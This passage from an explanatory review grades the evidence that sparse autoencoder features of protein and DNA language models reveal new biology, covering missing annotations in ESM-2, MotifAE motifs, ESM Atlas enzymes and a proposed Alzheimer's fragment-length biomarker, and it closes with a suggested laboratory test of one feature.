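First-grade evidence can be very convincing, but it only shows that the feature found something biologists already knew. New biology can begin at the second grade, although related sequences are not fully independent evidence because the model also learned from them. The likely phages among LAMBDA's 305 unannotated regions reach this grade, though they came from classifiers rather than a feature. Laboratory measurements are more independent, but if the data already exist, a researcher with thousands of features can pick one that happens to fit. A fourth-grade test avoids this problem because the researcher makes the prediction before the data exist.

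### Missing labels and binding sites in ESM-2

Simon and Zou looked for missing annotations among their features' false positives. One was the Nudix box mentioned earlier, which was labeled in that protein's InterPro entry but not in Swiss-Prot. The feature involved, f/939, activates on a single conserved residue, and every other protein that activated it strongly has the label in Swiss-Prot. Another feature, f/436, activates across about 80 residues of the peptidase S1 domain, which belongs to a large family of enzymes that cut other proteins. One protein that strongly activated this feature had no label for the domain in Swiss-Prot but did in InterPro.

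Both cases have first-grade evidence. InterPro confirms that the motif or domain is somewhere in the protein, but not that the feature fires in the right place. The position is probably right for the Nudix box, because the surrounding sequence closely resembles the labelled examples.

Simon and Zou write that false positives often indicate missing annotations. Their preprint presents three cases and doesn't say how many false positives they checked, so we can't tell how often this happens. Looking up a random sample of 100 false positives in InterPro would give an estimate.

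Their third case, which is closer to a discovery, involves one of the glycosyltransferase features that match no Swiss-Prot concept (numbered both 9046 and 9047 in the preprint). For most of the proteins that activate it, Swiss-Prot's text mentions the enzyme's activity but no binding sites. One protein does have labelled sites, for a magnesium ion and for UDP-GlcNAc, the molecule that supplies the sugar. The feature activates on a residue next to each labelled one.

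Simon and Zou used this labelled protein to predict magnesium-binding sites in its unlabelled relatives. For example, if the feature fires on residue 103 of the labelled protein and residue 104 binds magnesium, then when the feature fires on residue 88 of a relative, residue 89 is the predicted binding site. The evidence is second-grade and rests on a single labelled protein. They say the predicted sites still need validation.

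### MotifAE's search for short motifs

Short motifs are a good place to look for new biology because curators have confirmed so few of them. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* describes an SAE designed to find more. The SAE was trained on the last layer of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, using 2.2 million proteins chosen to represent different predicted structures. It has 40,960 features, about 46 of which are active at each residue.

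MotifAE differs from an ordinary SAE in one term of its training loss, which encourages nearby residues to have similar features. For residue $i$, let $D_i$ list the total difference in feature strengths between that residue and each of the next three. In a protein of $n$ residues, the extra term is

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \frac{1}{n-3} \sum_i \operatorname{softmin}(D_i) \cdot D_i ,$$

where softmin gives most of the weight to the smallest difference. If the three differences are 5, 0.4 and 6, their plain average is 3.8, but the residue adds only about 0.47 to the sum. A residue therefore avoids most of the penalty if just one of the next three resembles it. This suits proteins, because every second residue of a strand tends to face the same way, as does every third or fourth residue of a helix.

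The researchers tested MotifAE on 270 known motifs from the ELM database, each with at least 20 experimentally verified residues. For each motif, they found the feature that best separated residues inside it from those outside. These features had a median AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary SAE of the same size, and 114 motifs had a feature that scored above 0.9. One of the best features detects the site where the enzyme Csk attaches a phosphate to proteins of the Src family. It had an AUROC of 0.97 across 12 proteins and activated most strongly on the tyrosine that receives the phosphate.

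The comparison with the ordinary SAE is fair, since both had 40,960 chances to match each motif. But the scores are probably too high, because the study doesn't describe retesting the chosen features on other proteins.

A feature with a high AUROC may also be poor at finding new examples of a motif, because AUROC, unlike precision, doesn't fall when a concept is rare. A feature that fires on 82% of a motif's residues and 2% of all others has an AUROC of 0.90. But if the motif is eight residues long and occurs in one of every 100 proteins, and each protein has 500 residues, fewer than 1% of the residues the feature fires on belong to the motif.

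Some of MotifAE's matches are also very general. Feature f27416 matches 17 different motifs, all at the end of the protein chain, so its activation doesn't identify which motif is present. It responds to more than position, though, since it fires in 96% of proteins with a known motif at that end and in only 39% of random proteins.

To search for unknown motifs, the researchers started with 6,421 features that activate on stretches of 5 to 30 residues. For each feature, they aligned up to 1,000 strongly activated stretches, discarded those that didn't fit, and counted how often each amino acid appeared at each of five positions. For instance, two features produced the pattern RRHRR and two others produced LPLP, where each letter stands for an amino acid.

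The researchers suggest that features with well-defined patterns may correspond to novel motifs, but they haven't confirmed any. That would require linking a pattern to a function, which they leave to future studies. A pattern alone is weak evidence, because aligning short sequences and discarding those that don't fit will make the pattern clearer in almost any collection. Some of the patterns also plainly reflect composition, since roughly 400 features fire almost exclusively on one amino acid. And because MotifAE's training rewards similar features at nearby residues, a feature that fires on a few consecutive residues doesn't show that ESM-2 treats them as a unit.

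### Features and protein stability

The same study also has third-grade evidence from 177 deep mutational scans. The researchers tested whether features activate most strongly at the residues where mutations do the most damage. The best feature for each scan had a median correlation of 0.41 with the damage, compared with 0.33 for the ordinary SAE. However, conservation scores, which measure how rarely a position changes during evolution, did as well or better.

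What a conservation score can't tell us is why a position matters. It may hold the protein together, bind a partner or take part in a reaction. To separate these reasons, the researchers gave every feature a switch:

$$f_i' = g_i f_i, \qquad g_i \in \{0, 1\}.$$

They rebuilt ESM-2's activations from the features left on, then used the model's last step to convert them into amino acid probabilities. A mutation's score was the log probability of the new amino acid minus that of the normal one. They trained only the feature switches, so that the scores would agree with measured effects on folding stability.

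The researchers set the switches using 285 small domains and tested them on 127 others from different sequence clusters. Training left 1,404 features on. On the test domains, the median correlation with measured stability was 0.61, compared with 0.43 for ESM-2 itself.

Because the test domains were unfamiliar, this is much better evidence than picking the best feature for each experiment. But ESM-2 was not trained on stability data, so some of the improvement must come from the labels. Training a probe on the same 285 domains would show how much the features add. The selected features also tend to fire on residues buried inside the domain, and biologists have long known that a well-packed core keeps a protein stable.

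The researchers then strengthened the selected features to design more stable domains. The new versions had more water-repelling residues in the core, and FoldX, a physics-based program, predicted they would be more stable. The researchers didn't make any of these proteins in a laboratory.

### The ESM Atlas and unknown enzymes

Biohub's *ESM Atlas* groups proteins into 7.7 million clusters by the similarity of their ESMC features. Biohub claims that the Atlas reveals connections missing from existing databases, including evolutionary links between gene-editing enzymes in distant branches of life. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target* (2026) gives the example of Fanzor and TnpB proteins, which the Atlas groups together despite their low sequence similarity. This grouping is a good sign for the clustering method, but biologists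 had already described Fanzors as relatives of TnpB in 2013.

Proteins share a cluster in the Atlas because ESMC represents them similarly. The cluster is therefore a hypothesis that they are related, not independent evidence of it. Comparing their structures or testing their activity would provide that evidence.

Biohub's laboratory experiments tested a different part of the release. Biohub used its structure predictor, ESMFold2, to design proteins that bind five targets in cancer and immunology. Between 36% and 88% of the small designs and 15–29% of the antibody-based designs bound their targets. These results are impressive for protein design, but the experiments didn't test whether SAE features match their descriptions. In *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a set of slides about Biohub's preprint, Yoo also mentions laboratory validation only for the designed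 binders. Latent Space's *ESM*, the notes to a podcast interview with Biohub's head of science, describes using SAEs to find features that predict unknown biology, but gives no example.

*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* describes a linear classifier trained on the features to assign 4,868 known microbial enzymes to 161 types of reaction. Given only which 64 features were strongest in each protein, the classifier was right for 78.9% of held-out proteins, compared with 80.5% for BLASTp, the standard program for finding similar sequences. Adding the strengths of the features raised the classifier's accuracy to 85.6%.

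The features should be most useful when BLASTp finds no similar sequence, which happened for 12.6% of the test proteins. For these, the correct reaction was among the classifier's top five guesses 62.1% of the time. But BLASTp could search only the 3,894 training proteins, while a biologist would search every known enzyme and find a relative more often. When BLASTp did find a similar sequence in this test, it was right about 92% of the time.

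The paper's accuracy figures are also inconsistent. It reports that the correct reaction was in the classifier's top five for 88.5% of all test proteins, but only 65.6% of the least familiar ones, which it says make up 61% of the test set. Even if the top five had included the correct reaction for every other protein, the overall figure would be only 79%.

In a harder test, the researchers left one type of reaction out of training and had the classifier assign the enzymes that catalyze it to one of seven broad classes. It was right 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a classifier that used short combinations of amino acids and 14.3% for guessing. Although the classifier was still wrong more than half the time, the features seem to carry some information about chemistry that applies to reaction types not used in training.

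The paper reports 169,859 candidate enzymes among the poorly characterised clusters in the Atlas. The researchers found them by searching the names of the clusters' Pfam domains for words such as "hydrolase" and "kinase", so the candidates come from an older annotation method, not from the features. The paper's breakdown by enzyme class accounts for only 24,567 of them. The researchers haven't tested any of the candidates in the lab and leave large-scale prediction across the Atlas to future work.

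They do suggest how a test could work. If the features behind a prediction describe the catalytic site of a serine hydrolase, an enzyme that uses a serine to break bonds by adding water, a laboratory can measure that activity. Doing so for a protein that no other method identifies as a hydrolase would be a grade-four test.

### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire and the neuroscience company Prima Mente make the boldest claim of a discovery. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* calls their result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

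The result concerns fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. In a living cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, which protect it from being cut. Many fragments are therefore about 167 bases long, enough to wrap around one spool plus a short stretch of linker DNA. Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model, on DNA sequences that include methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes a cell uses. The company then trained a classifier on Pleiades's activations to predict from a blood sample whether a person has Alzheimer's disease.

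Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines what this classifier relied on. The researchers trained an SAE on Pleiades's last layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. This surprised the researchers because earlier work had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, not fragment length.

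They then tested the idea without Pleiades. For each person, they calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 genome regions, which gave 2,478 values. They repeatedly resampled the training data from 81 people, kept the 11 values that were useful in at least 90% of the samples, and fitted a simple statistical model to them. They tested the model on data from 25 people in another study.

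| Measurements used | AUROC in the test group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types that released the DNA | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did best of the three individual measurements, but the intervals overlap a lot. With only 25 people, we can't be confident that it predicts Alzheimer's better than methylation does, or much better than guessing.

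The combined model scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. But a model that doesn't work on another study's samples would give the same result.

Fragment length could also reflect how the blood was handled. If patients' samples waited longer before processing than healthy people's, more white blood cells would burst and release long pieces of DNA. The researchers reduced such effects by ranking each person's measurements against that person's own values in other regions. Testing on a second group also helps, although both groups come from studies in Oxford. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may track a confounder and that experiments are needed to establish a biological mechanism.

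This is third-grade evidence, based on patient data instead of mutation data. The companies that proposed the biomarker also tested it. Prima Mente has its own laboratory, but Goodfire describes experimental validation as a goal of the collaboration and doesn't report a result. Tests in larger groups of patients are under way.

### Searching for unknown concepts

Researchers had already used fragment length to detect cancer. The possible discovery is its connection with Alzheimer's. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are especially good at finding "unknown" concepts, meaning those a researcher couldn't have named in advance as the answer to a particular question, even if the concepts themselves are well understood.

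Some applications of SAEs take a concept as input, and others produce one as output. In the studies where SAEs did poorly, the researchers chose the concept first. One evaluation used 500 concepts and found that asking a language model whether a text contained a concept worked better than using an SAE feature. Prompting was also better at steering a model's output towards a chosen concept. After negative results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority.

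SAEs did well when the goal was to find the concept itself. In one study, researchers wanted to know what made people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of a large set of headlines, selected the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe those features. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives they tried, including asking a language model directly.

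Peng and colleagues add that an unreliable feature does little harm in such a search. Once researchers have used a feature to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests attract clicks, they can label which headlines are about protests and test the hypothesis directly. This test doesn't need the SAE, and a bad hypothesis will fail it.

How well this argument applies to biology depends on how easy the suggestion is to check. It applies well to the Alzheimer's case, because anyone with the sequencing data can measure fragment length without Pleiades. It applies less well to an undescribed binding site, because no one can label thousands of proteins for a site that hasn't been characterised. Checking that suggestion takes laboratory work, and the less reliable the features are, the more of that work is wasted.

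Peng and colleagues also recognise that their division isn't absolute. Some newer methods use SAEs successfully on known concepts, and a researcher who cares mainly about steering may reasonably find the argument for discovery irrelevant.

### Many candidates and few tests

The table shows how far each search has progressed.

| Candidates | Number | Best evidence so far | New laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|---|
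| Nudix motif and peptidase S1 domain (Simon and Zou) | 2 proteins | Grade 1 | None reported |
| Glycosyltransferase binding sites (Simon and Zou) | Not stated | Grade 2 | None reported |
| Features with short sequence patterns (MotifAE) | 6,421 | Grade 3 at most, and no new motif confirmed | None reported |
| Features linked to folding stability (MotifAE) | 1,404 | Grade 3, as a group | None reported |
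| Poorly characterised enzymes in the Atlas | 169,859 | Grade 2, from Pfam domains | None reported |
| Fragment length in Alzheimer's (Goodfire) | 1 | Grade 3 | None reported |

None of these works reports an experiment designed to test a prediction based on a feature. In MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, Gujral says that once the models are much more powerful, people could learn new biology by opening them up.

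Producing more candidates won't help unless researchers can also discard the false ones. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 unmatched features and 100 of them mark undescribed biology. If a set of computer checks passes 80% of these and 5% of the others, 575 features pass, but only 80 of them mark undescribed biology. A laboratory that chose among the 575 at random would test a false candidate about six times out of seven.

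Written descriptions can make weak candidates look stronger than they are. According to Yoo, the GPT-5 agents that described ESMC's features checked their descriptions against held-out data, which should remove some poor ones. But the agents worked from Swiss-Prot's annotations of the proteins that most strongly activate each feature, so they would tend to describe an unknown site in terms of what is already known about those proteins.

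### Whether older tools would find the same thing

Biologists have found unlabelled sites for decades by comparing sequences. To predict the glycosyltransferase binding sites, for example, one could align each unlabelled protein with the labelled one and see which residues line up with its binding site. If the alignment and the feature identify the same residues, the feature may be convenient but isn't necessary for finding the sites.

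The MotifAE study didn't compare its motif search with an older program, because the researchers thought that no current model can discover motifs systematically without labels. This seems too strong, since MEME, a program from the 1990s, finds recurring patterns in unlabelled sequences. Someone has to choose a set of proteins that might share a motif before running MEME, whereas MotifAE searched 2.3 million proteins at once. But the researchers could have given MEME the proteins that activate a particular feature and checked whether it found the same pattern.

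Features are more likely to add information when proteins are too distantly related to align. A failed BLASTp search isn't enough to show that they are, because BLASTp compares sequences one pair at a time, and profile searches, such as those behind Pfam, can detect more distant relatives. A feature that finds a real site after a good profile search has failed would be much better evidence that SAEs can lead to new biology.

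### A test for one feature

The glycosyltransferase feature would be a good subject for a fourth-grade test because researchers can use it to predict specific binding sites. They would first check that the feature reappears in a retrained SAE and rule out the other simple explanations for an unmatched feature. They would then predict the binding sites separately with an alignment and a profile search, and choose proteins where the feature marks different residues than those methods do. If all the methods agree, an experiment can confirm the site but can't show that the feature contributed anything.

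Suppose the researchers choose five proteins and, in each one, mutate four residues that the feature predicts will bind UDP-GlcNAc and four control residues where it predicts no binding. The controls should be equally conserved and buried, because mutations at conserved or buried positions tend to be harmful anyway. For each mutant, they measure how well it binds UDP-GlcNAc and, separately, whether it still folds. The people taking the measurements shouldn't know which mutations are controls.

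| Mutations at predicted residues | Mutations at control residues | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Often stop binding, but the protein folds | Rarely affect binding | The feature marks a binding site |
| Often stop binding because the protein unfolds | Rarely affect folding or binding | The feature marks residues important for structure |
| Often stop binding | Stop binding equally often | The feature tracks conservation or some other general property |
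| Rarely affect binding | Rarely affect binding | The predicted sites are wrong |

If 14 of the 20 predicted mutations stopped binding without unfolding the protein, compared with 4 of the 20 controls, the one-sided p-value would be about 0.002, treating the mutations as independent. A positive result would add new binding sites of a known kind to a known family of enzymes. It would also show that an unmatched feature can correctly predict something that the older methods miss.

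A feature with no suggested function is harder to test, because researchers don't know what to measure. For a short pattern like those from MotifAE, they could attach a stretch of amino acids that matches it to an unrelated protein and see whether that protein moves to a different part of the cell, breaks down faster or binds new partners. As a control, they would attach the same amino acids in scrambled order. If only the original order changes the protein's behaviour, amino acid composition alone can't explain the effect. They could then mutate the stretch in its natural protein to see whether it does the same job there.
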